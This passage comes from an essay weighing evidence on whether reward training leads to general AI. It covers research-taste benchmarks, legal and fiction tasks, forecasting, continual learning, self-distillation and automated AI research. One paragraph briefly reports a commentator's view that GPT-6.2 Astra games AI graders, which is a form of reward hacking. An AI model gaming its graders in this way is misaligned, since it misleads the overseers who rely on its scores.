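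| Model | Multiplier with the scorer | Multiplier without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Both models lost at least half of their efficiency without the scorer, though with four tasks the drops could be due to chance. The human experts had used the scorer, so the last column probably understates how well models would compare with people working without it. The newer model, Opus 5.0, was about 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the scorer and about 9.5 times as efficient without it. These results match Todd's hypothesis, which predicts that models will be weaker on the messier version but improve at a similar rate.

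Hiding the scorer does not make a task fully open-ended, because the researchers still chose the problem and a score existed. Success also did not require a new kind of idea, since none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of the human ones, contained a component absent from the published literature. The best experts showed better judgement about evidence. They measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

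### Research taste without a scorer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a different part of research taste and got much worse results. The task was to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, with no experiments to run or results to learn from. The correct answer was the proposal that experienced researchers preferred.

Getting reliable ratings from the researchers was difficult. Ten of them rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four raters per proposal. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues then had the raters discuss their ratings in pairs and kept only the judgements the raters felt strongly about, which raised agreement to 68%. Dropping pairs of proposals with similar ratings left 92 comparisons with an estimated agreement of 77%.

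The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better than chance. Sarah Wang tested newer models in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

Even Fable 5's result could be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses has about a 3% chance of scoring 60% or more. But if all 19 models in the original study had guessed independently, there would have been about a 40% chance of at least one scoring that high. Fable 5 also did better when it reasoned for longer, rising from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, which is some evidence of real skill.

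One mistake explains much of the gap between Fable and the experts. Each proposal answers a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests would miss. Models tend to pick the proposal that answers its question most directly, even though they are instructed not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Some of the poor performance may therefore come from a correctable bias rather than an inability to recognize good research.

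### Why the two tests disagree

*TasteVal* suggests that the best model already has better research taste than experts, while *TASTE* suggests that most models have almost none. One reason for the difference is that they test different skills. *TasteVal* tests designing experiments and interpreting results, which *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research taste, classes as "tactical taste". *TASTE* is closer to testing whether a model can choose which problems are worth researching.

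Models also get much more help in *TasteVal*, where they can try an idea, see the score and change course, so a poor first choice wastes only some computing time. METR's risk report from early 2026, which Cooper and colleagues cite, found agents exceptionally good at "hill-climbable" problems, where people or programs can easily test many small improvements. It also found their judgement significantly worse than human experts'.

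The amount of effort also differs. A *TasteVal* attempt can last 120 hours, with no limit on how much the model writes. In *TASTE*, even the most thorough models wrote only a few thousand tokens per comparison. Readers on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the experts in *TASTE* could talk to each other while the models could not, and that neither had enough time to form a considered opinion. One reader estimated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal.

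The last difference is that *TASTE* counts the experts' preferences as correct by definition, whereas an experiment can prove them wrong. If the experts share a mistaken preference, a model with better judgement will lose points. This is a good reason not to treat 77% as the upper limit of research taste. It is a less convincing explanation for scores near 50%, because a good judge should agree with experienced researchers more often than random guessing would.

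In a third test, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature in four areas of AI up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026. A language model broke each idea into parts, such as the problem and the proposed approach, and looked for matches. By this measure, the human papers covered only about 12% of each other's ideas. The models' proposals covered about 2% of the human papers' ideas, or 18% of the human level.

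In blinded reviews, experts gave the worst ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that the low match doesn't come from models finding good directions that people overlooked. AI proposals fell furthest behind human papers on expected chance of success. They often identified the same problems as people but seldom proposed the same approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

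The *IdeaTaste* models include small, cheap ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the best systems. Still, models did better at finding a subject that researchers care about than at finding a promising way to study it, and more attempts without feedback didn't fix this. Together, the three tests support the coverage argument more strongly than Todd's single example does. Models do best where they can quickly correct mistakes by running experiments, and worst where they have to choose in advance. The tests do not yet show whether the weaker skill has a ceiling, because *TASTE* is too small to measure a trend and *IdeaTaste* is too new.

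### Law and fiction

Some of the steepest trends Todd describes are in professional work. Harvey, a company that sells AI for lawyers, built a set of realistic legal tasks for agents. According to the results Todd cites, GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

A score can jump from zero even if the ability improved gradually, because small gains in reliability compound, as with the OSWorld checkpoints. If a task has 50 requirements, meeting each one 96.4% of the time instead of 90% raises the completion rate from about 0.5% to 16%. Scores could rise much further if models kept getting more reliable, but they would level off if a few requirements depended on judgement that models don't acquire.

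Legal work also includes many tasks that a developer can check, such as finding a clause or citing the right document. Todd reports that spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026. This shows that customers find it useful, but they may be buying it mainly for the checkable tasks.

Creative writing is a better test because a story's quality can't be checked against a document. On Text Arena, where people choose between texts by different models, the best models have improved steadily, apart from a setback with Claude Opus 4.8. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI text to passages by famous authors, including Ursula Le Guin, more than half the time.

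Both results measure a reader's immediate preference. A vote between two models can show which is better, but not how close either is to a good human writer. The newspaper quiz does compare AI with people, but it uses passages taken out of their books, and a reader can enjoy a passage without learning whether its author could develop a character over 400 pages.

Todd adds that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these books earn about 10% of revenue. By those figures, they earn less than half as much as other books on average. The revenue shows that some readers will pay for these books, but sales also depend on price and marketing, so it doesn't establish how good the writing is.

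### Forecasting and persuasion

*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. No AI had won it before. Forecasting has long seemed to depend on judgement, and the result of a forecast can take months to arrive.

In a separate comparison, Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points, so the earlier gap was not a ceiling on the bots' performance.

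Persuasion depends on other people's reactions, which simulations may get wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that models stay below human level wherever a task is slow or social. But both tasks have a definite outcome, since a forecasting question resolves and a person either donates or doesn't. Developers can also train models to forecast without waiting, by asking about past events the models have not read about, and they can measure persuasion by comparing people's opinions before and after a conversation. Choosing a research programme or running a company is different, because the outcome may take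 years and nobody can say what would have happened under a different choice.

### A growing chasm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more pessimistic about open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on checkable and open-ended tasks.

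There is good evidence for a large gap between skill at checkable tasks and skill at other tasks. None of the six models in Hong's November test met Epoch's staff standard on any task, although two of them top Epoch's capabilities index. The newest models may have become more uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but very low in wisdom, able to solve extremely hard problems but often unable to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, as one would expect if training against graders had gone wrong. This is one commentator's impression, though it fits Astra's poor result on *TASTE*.

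A growing gap between scores on checkable tasks and other tasks does not by itself favour a lower ceiling over a delay. In the invented example at the start, the gap grew over the past year under both hypotheses, from 38 to 46 points with a delay and from 33 to 46 with a ceiling. Over the next two years, it shrinks to 22 points with a two-year delay, because checkable tasks have little room left to improve, but grows to 57 with a ceiling of 40%. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the past but Todd is right about the future, the gap will start to close as scores on checkable tasks approach 100%.

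The gap between models' skill at checkable tasks and their skill at other tasks would need careful measurement. Test makers keep replacing easy checkable tests with harder ones, which can keep the measured gap large even when the models' abilities are converging. But a gap on a fixed pair of tests can close just because one test has no difficult questions left.

### Where the gains came from

Even if Todd's trends continue and models match experts at judging arguments by 2028, that would not show that practice on mathematics and programming caused the improvement. Between one model and the next, a laboratory may change the base model, add expert-written examples, use more inference compute and reward answers that a grader likes. Each of these changes could improve a model's philosophy or fiction without any carry-over from checkable tasks.

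The available comparisons give mixed evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that experimental taste may be improving as a by-product of general progress, because laboratories may not yet be training for it directly. If so, some carry-over is already happening, though it could come from better pre-training rather than from training on automatic rewards. However, in August, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other tests, but not on the conceptual reasoning index. If carry-over were strong and even, a company's best model on other tests would usually be its best on that index too.

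To separate the causes, a laboratory could give copies of one base model different amounts of reward training on checkable tasks alone. It would then test every copy on LMCA, *TASTE* and a set of hand-graded projects, with the same limit on answer length. If scores rose with the amount of training, the laboratory could attribute the rise to skill carrying over from the checkable tasks. Extending the training far enough would also show whether open-ended scores began to flatten while checkable scores continued to rise.

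The cause of the improvement affects cost and coverage, even if users only care about the result. Carry-over adds almost no cost, since one set of training environments helps with thousands of other tasks. With expert examples and graders, developers have to pay for each skill separately, and can't easily take a model beyond what the experts can describe. Todd's trends could continue for several years on that basis, but would then slow first in areas where developers had not collected expert judgements or where experts could not agree.

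## Whether learning from little experience needs a different method

Some valuable knowledge can only be learned on the job, such as how one company's systems fit together, what a particular client dislikes, or why the last attempt failed. People pick it up in small amounts, usually without a score, and developers can't put it into a training set beforehand. A good employee still learns it and remembers it a month later. Sceptics argue that a general worker must be able to do this, and that reward training doesn't produce the ability. They point to models' low sample efficiency and lack of continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after the main training has ended.

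In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that developers could easily train a model to do this. Patel thinks this misses why employees are valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so developers would have to build one training pipeline for this laboratory's slides, another for its next small task, and more for the hundred other judgements in a working day.

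### Patel's dilemma

The same essay argues that expecting AGI soon conflicts with supporting the current spending on reward training. AI companies pay to drill models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In the essay's view, AGI is not near unless models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and if they will, the drilling is pointless because they could pick up Excel as a new employee does.

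The spending is weak evidence that AGI is far off. A company that sells AI to offices earns money from Excel skills this year, whatever it expects for 2030. Preparation also helps fast learners, which is why accountants take courses before their first job. Patel accepts that it makes more sense to train a model to use common tools once than to have every copy learn them separately. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that drilling a model in enough different skills may be what teaches it to learn on the job.

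Others reply that models only need to get good enough at AI research to find the missing method. In December 2025, Patel thought it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

### The reply from scale

Low sample efficiency matters less if a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over many uses, but this works badly for skills needed in only a few places. If a skill takes 1,000 training tasks, making the tasks and training on them would cost $2.6 million to $4.4 million at the prices Barber and Denain collected. Over ten million uses, that adds 26 to 44 cents to each. If the only user is a biology laboratory that needs the skill 5,000 times, it adds $520 to $880 to each use.

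For local skills, optimists rely on what a model learns within a session, while its parameters stay fixed. Patel gave an example in an essay that Mowshowitz answers in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). When Patel writes an essay with a language model, the model's first few paragraphs are bad and he rewrites them. After seeing the rewrites, the model starts to make good suggestions, but it loses what it learned about his style when the session ends.

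Optimists expect longer sessions to fix most of this, and saved material can help in the meantime. Mowshowitz suggests keeping a file of good examples for the model to read at the start of each session, and building tools for the parts it does poorly. Lambert argues in *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that letting a model look up past chats and corrections can help a lot without changing its parameters.

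Patel answers with the analogy of a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt, sends the student away at the first mistake, and writes instructions for the next student, who has never held the instrument. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

The reader who commented on Patel's dilemma also suggests looking at a company's thousands of copies of a model as a group. Each copy might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but the group could notice a weakness, collect examples from many customers, build a training environment and update the model. The group might then learn a new job faster than a person. The reader concedes that this fails for skills like winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

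### How large is the gap in sample efficiency?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is 50,000 times as much at 10 trillion and a million times as much at 200 trillion.

Larger models learn more from each token, so one hope is that size alone will close the gap. Patel tests this with a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of pre-training:

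prediction error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits computing power between N and D most efficiently, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or 82%, as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Both figures are far smaller than the 50,000-fold gap, but the formula describes one way of training on text and doesn't rule out better ones.

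*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. In one experiment the essay describes, researchers masked the visual cues that help players recognize objects in a simple video game. People took over 20 minutes to finish the masked version, compared with under 2 minutes for the original.

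Prior knowledge explains part of the gap, but it is harder to say where people get so much of it. Patel points out that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the parameters of a pre-trained model, which take up terabytes. Rich sensory experience doesn't seem essential, because people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else.

In a reply to the essay, Byrnes makes the comparison fairer by imagining that any known general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of video, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm would then drive like a person, because otherwise companies would have used it instead of collecting billions of miles of data. The essay's author concedes that a few ideas are still missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm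 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though nobody has run that experiment.

### What the context window can hold

As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token in a KV cache so that it can refer back to them later. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares this cache with the parameters in Meta's Llama 3 70B. The cache grows by 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits, with each token. The 70 billion parameters take up 16 bits each, and Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 0.075 bits per token. The model therefore stores about 35 million times as many bits for a token in its context as for a token in its training data.

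This helps to explain why models learn so quickly within a session and why the method comes to need so much memory. Someone who takes in 2,000 words an hour at work will take in about two million in six months. At one token per word, Llama's cache for those six months would fill about 650 gigabytes, nearly five times as much as the model itself, and every job would need a separate cache. An agent would reach that size much sooner, after fifteen tasks as long as the ones in Xiaomi's training.

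Most of the cache is raw detail that will never matter again, while the parameters hold patterns shared by millions of documents, so the 35-million-fold difference doesn't measure how much more the model learns. Developers can also shrink the cache, and a hundredfold reduction would bring the six months' cache down to 6.5 gigabytes. Patel therefore doesn't regard memory design as the main obstacle. But he thinks compression is part of learning, since people improve at a job by keeping a few insights and forgetting most of the details.

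A model also has to make good use of a long context. Dario Amodei told Patel that performance can fall when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it. The obvious remedy is to train on longer contexts, but each attempt would then take more compute.

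### An unfamiliar programming language

An educated person can learn a new programming language from a manual and some practice. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could do the same in *Position*, a paper arguing for a different kind of pre-training. They used Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Befunge, in which the program runs around a two-dimensional grid. The models got the full rules and some worked examples. The tasks were easy, such as printing two letters or sorting five items, but average accuracy was 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. OpenAI's o1 did best by a wide margin, yet it sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time.

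In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) found much the same with newer models. They wrote 80 problems that the best models always solved in Python. In five obscure languages, the models solved between 0% and 11%, and three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 points. According to an earlier summary of *EsoLang-Bench*, examples in the context mostly activate what a model learned in training and do not teach it anything new.

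That conclusion did not hold once the models could practise. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave agents the same problems and a workspace where they could save files and run programs as often as they liked. The table shows GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck.

| Conditions | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| One answer, with the manual | 2.5% |
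| One answer, with the manual and three examples | 2.5% |
| Up to five rounds of corrections | 6.2% |
| Workspace, writing Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| Workspace, any method | 98.8% |

GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Both models are older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable, so the test is no longer hard for the best agents when they have tools. The test was already weak evidence against reward training, because the model that did best in 2025 had received the most of it.

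The agents succeeded mostly through a workaround. In Brainfuck and Befunge, they wrote Python programs that generated the code, and reused parts of those programs on later problems. That would satisfy an employer, but it is different from becoming fluent in the language. The interpreter also gave the agents instant feedback on every try, so we can't infer much from the experiment about jobs where feedback is rare and vague.

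Sharma and colleagues also gave weaker agents a written account of the successful strategy, and it hardly helped. Then they gave the agents a small library of working helper code, without any solutions. In Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 solved problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. So Patel was right, in his saxophone example, that instructions may fail to pass on a skill, and tools can do it instead, as Mowshowitz argued. But this works only for skills that someone can turn into a program, and only if the next model is capable enough to use the program.

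### Moving experience into the parameters

A model can retain what it learns after a session ends, without filling the context window, only if its parameters change. Patel points out that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and that almost none of this use improves the model. In the exceptions, a model learns one narrow task from all its users. The code editor Cursor, for example, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accept, with more than 400 million requests a day. A single user's session provides far too little data for this kind of training, though it may be enough to teach a person.

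The other difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same parameters for many skills, so adjusting them for a new task can damage old skills. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, showed this by training a Qwen model on three skills in sequence. When the model learned by imitating worked examples, its performance on each skill dropped as soon as training moved on to the next.

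Their remedy, on-policy self-distillation, uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the student, answers a question without help. The other, the teacher, has relevant experience in its context, such as an expert's answer. The teacher doesn't write anything. It assigns a probability to each token that the student wrote, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In effect, each token receives a reward:

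reward = ln(probability with the experience / probability without it)

If the experience raises a token's probability from 2% to 40%, the reward is ln 20, or +3.0, while a drop from 30% to 3% gives ln 0.1, or −2.3. The student gets feedback on every token and needs no automatic scorer. Because it trains on its own answers, which are already likely under its current parameters, the changes stay small and do less damage to other skills.

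With this method, the Qwen model learned the three skills in sequence and kept the earlier ones. The researchers also used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach it about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended.

| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right article in the context | 91% | 100% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
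| Imitating answers to questions | 80% | 80% |
| Predicting the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |

The indirect questions required conclusions that no single training question covered, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025. On these, self-distillation did nearly as well as giving the model the article, without using any context space. It should also work better with stronger models, because it relies on the teacher's ability to learn from its context. Compared with imitation, self-distillation did worse with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter model.

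The skill gains persisted when the model had up to 128 attempts per question, so training had done more than make its existing solutions more reliable. But the model learned from expert demonstrations, which are rarely available in a new job. Training also took about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation, and the model still forgot some of what it had learned before. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a related experiment in which its method taught a model a coding task with a better balance between new skill and forgetting than GRPO did.

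### Learning from the model's own attempts

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes something closer to learning on the job. An agent played six text games four times each, trained on what it had learned, and then started again with an empty context. After five such cycles, or 20 attempts per game, its average score had risen from 7.1 to 47.0. Reward training often uses more than 20 attempts on one problem in a single training step. The agent was tested on the same games it had practised, which is a fair test of learning one job but doesn't show that the skill would help with another.

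Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They tried the method on five reasoning models, with full solutions to mathematics problems in the teacher's context, and all five got worse on competition problems. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%, while the least affected model's score fell from 61.2% to 60.4%.

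The likely cause is that the teacher already has the solution. It seldom needs to recheck its reasoning, so it gives a low probability to words like "wait" and "maybe" that introduce a recheck. The student learns to write fewer of these words, even though it doesn't have the solution. The trained models did at least as well as before when they had to answer briefly, but worse when they could think for longer. In a comparison on the smallest model, a larger teacher without the solution raised the score to 39.2%, while the same teacher with the solution lowered it to 35.0%.

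Shenfeld and colleagues had found the opposite with a reasoning model on medical questions, where accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7% and answers got only slightly shorter. The results may differ because the medical questions depended more on knowledge, which a demonstration can supply, while the competition problems depended more on searching for an approach. If so, self-distillation may be better suited to learning a workplace's facts and habits than to solving its hard problems.

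The method also shares a weakness with reward training. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) finds that the method readily strengthens behaviour that already appears in the student's attempts but has trouble adding new behaviour. If the student never takes a step that the experience shows to be useful, the teacher has no tokens from that step to reward.

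Errors can also build up. Self-distillation doesn't need a score, but it assumes that the model drew the right lesson from its session. A wrong lesson that would have disappeared with the context becomes permanent, and then affects the experience the model collects next. *ReSAIL* (2026) cites evidence that repeated rounds can make agents worse, and proposes concentrating on the steps where the added information changes the teacher's predictions most. Some experiments use outside help to draw the lessons. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026), a separate model, DeepSeek-V4, usually summarizes the experience.

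Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might work with an AI for a week and then give it a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the model would learn the week's lessons if the rating was good. One rating a week is very little protection against learning the wrong lessons. Mowshowitz quotes a reply to Patel from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing for themselves whether something went well. Current AIs are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each update, but Greenblatt thinks both are differences of degree and are already shrinking.

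### Practice in simulations the model builds

Patel also describes a more speculative idea he calls dreaming, in which a model would use its scarce real experience to build a simulation of the job, then practise in it thousands of times. The best precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing program that learns to predict what an Atari game will do next and plays through dozens of imagined steps for each real one. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person given the same amount of time.

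Byrnes doesn't accept this as evidence of human-like sample efficiency. If a program needs 40 million games to master chess or Go, he thinks all 40 million matter, even if all but 100 took place "in its head". He argues that people can't practice in their heads on that scale, because they can't pay attention to anything else while replaying a memory. This is a good objection to the claim that machines learn as people do. It matters less to an employer, who can pay for more computing power but has only one set of customers for the program to learn from.

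An Atari game has fixed rules and a visible score, while a workplace has neither. Language models can already produce some of their own practice material. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a system for training search agents without data or feedback from people. One model writes questions, and the record of how it constructed them gives the teacher extra information. But writing a question with a known answer is much easier than simulating how a client will react to a late delivery. An agent that practises with an inaccurate simulation of a client will learn habits that don't suit the real one, and more practice will strengthen them. Dreaming is therefore most promising where a model can often check its simulation against reality, as with software, and least promising where real feedback is rare, which is where the sceptics' argument needs an answer.

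### Proposals for a different foundation

Self-distillation and dreaming both start from a trained language model and add a stage after release. Some researchers think the foundation itself is wrong.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their "big world hypothesis": the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so any model of it is an approximation that needs constant updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, dreaming can't replace real experience. Sutton credits language models with about a quarter of intelligence, but Oak Lab's plan would replace the usual practice of training a model and then releasing it.

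Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps resetting a small share of a network's least-used units so that the network can still learn new things. Remembering what it learned earlier is a different problem, so keeping the ability to learn would not by itself prove Sutton's claim. Oak Lab's goal, which it has not yet reached, is a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

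Han and colleagues propose keeping reward training but replacing the text prediction that usually comes before it. They argue that predicting text teaches a model superficial patterns that later reward training can't undo. In their plan, a model learns to reason by being rewarded for solving artificial puzzles with a small vocabulary before it moves on to language. It would keep its knowledge in a separate memory and reason over a short context, so that it couldn't rely on accidental patterns in a long one.

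Han and colleagues' main evidence comes from Go on a small board. An agent trained only on rewards won every game against one that imitated top players. It also beat agents that had first imitated people and then trained on rewards, winning 66% or 92% of games depending on how strongly a penalty held those agents to their original style. They accept that both approaches could arrive at the same strategy with unlimited training and no penalty. They considered dropping the penalty impractical for language models, but ByteDance's *DAPO* recipe drops it. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a strict penalty than against learning from people first.

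Nobody has yet shown that reasoning learned on artificial puzzles transfers to language on a useful scale. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, and that generating experience during pre-training takes much more compute than using existing text.

LeCun proposes to replace text prediction as the core of the system. His model would learn how the world works by predicting an abstract description of what will happen next, leaving out unpredictable detail. It would then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Like dreaming, this relies on an internal simulation, but the simulation would be the foundation of the system instead of a later addition.

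Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he sees 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects an age of research from 2026. His company has raised $3 billion but has disclosed little about its work. He helped create the current methods, but he hasn't published an alternative, so it's impossible to say whether he would replace them or add to them.

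Byrnes expects a full replacement for today's method, closer to how the brain learns. He lists differences that he doesn't think larger models will remove: brains learn continually, plan with an internal model, and in his view never learn by pure imitation as language models do in pre-training. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports his guess that the right algorithm could reach human level on a single gaming graphics card, including its training. The essay instead predicts that most ways of closing the sample efficiency gap will need more computing power than today's models use. Byrnes has no prototype, so for now his case rests on what brains can do that existing algorithms can't.

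### Adding to current methods or replacing them

Self-distillation and dreaming both go beyond current methods, so if either proves necessary, the sceptics will have been right that reward training alone was not enough. The delay could still be short, because either method can start from an existing model and use the same chips. Reward training would also have made the new method possible, by producing agents competent enough to be given real work to learn from. Replacing language models with a new foundation would take longer, because its developers would first have to match what language models can already do.

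Forecasts differ mainly on how hard it will be to add continual learning. Lambert thinks true continual learning would take a scientific breakthrough that nobody can predict. In December 2025 Patel expected laboratories to release a first version within a year, and human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years. He compared it to learning from context, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who largely shares Patel's view of the problem, expects AI systems to speed up the research, so he gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as flexibly as people by the end of 2028.

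## Whether AI research is checkable enough to supply what is missing

Reward training may not be able to teach a model to learn a job the way people do. It could still lead to general intelligence if reward-trained models became good enough at AI research to discover a method that can teach this. AI research suits these models better than most professions do, because a computer can score much of the work. In November 2026, this argument led Patel to expect superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said it was "the better part of a decade" away.

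### From AI research to everything else

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to match or surpass the leading human specialists in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. That is a much higher standard than Legg's minimal AGI.

The argument has four premises:

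- Reward-trained models are very good at well-scoped problems, which have a clear goal and a reliable check.
- Much of AI research consists of such problems.
- Solving enough of them makes models better in general, including at the kinds of learning they now lack.
- The improvements come fast enough to fit many years of progress into one.

Patel accepts that models are still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. But it is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and he expects automated research to produce an equally large improvement within a year. His argument therefore only requires skill at mathematics to carry over to AI research, which would then produce models that are better at other work, such as law and fiction.

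### The record in mathematics

Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

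The solution took 10,000 agents 88 hours and 130 billion tokens. That is 13 million tokens per agent, about a hundred times the length of an attempt in Xiaomi's training. Noam Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that models do better when they think for longer, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so OpenAI has many agents think at once. He said this is less efficient than one long line of thought because no agent has the whole context, and that researchers still don't understand very well how the benefits change with this many agents.

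More results followed in November, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced the proof, and that in the same week Anthropic and OpenAI released rival proofs of VP ≠ VNP within five hours of each other. This 47-year-old conjecture implies that no short series of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for grids of numbers, when the grid is large.

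So decades of failure by experts are no longer a good reason to think AI can't solve a precisely stated problem. It is less clear how much reward training contributed to these results, since the Navier-Stokes run also used an enormous amount of inference compute and the Riemann proof had a human collaborator.

Toby Ord has a different reservation. He argues, in an essay that Patel quotes, that proof is only part of mathematics, and that AI has shown hardly any sign of asking powerful questions or discovering deep new fields. Patel agrees that AI has progressed more on tasks such as finding counterexamples than on building theories. But he points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord finds lacking, and thinks they matter less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for what it helps them understand, so inventing group theory was worth more than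 settling any number of isolated conjectures. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe produces a better model, and can use a recipe that works before anyone knows why it does.

This is a good answer for problems that someone has already made precise. Bernhard Riemann, for example, had stated in 1859 what the AI would have to prove about the prime numbers. There is no equally exact statement of what it would mean to learn a job from a few weeks' experience. A person or model would first have to turn that goal into a test, which requires something close to the ability that Ord finds missing.

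### Which research tasks have a score

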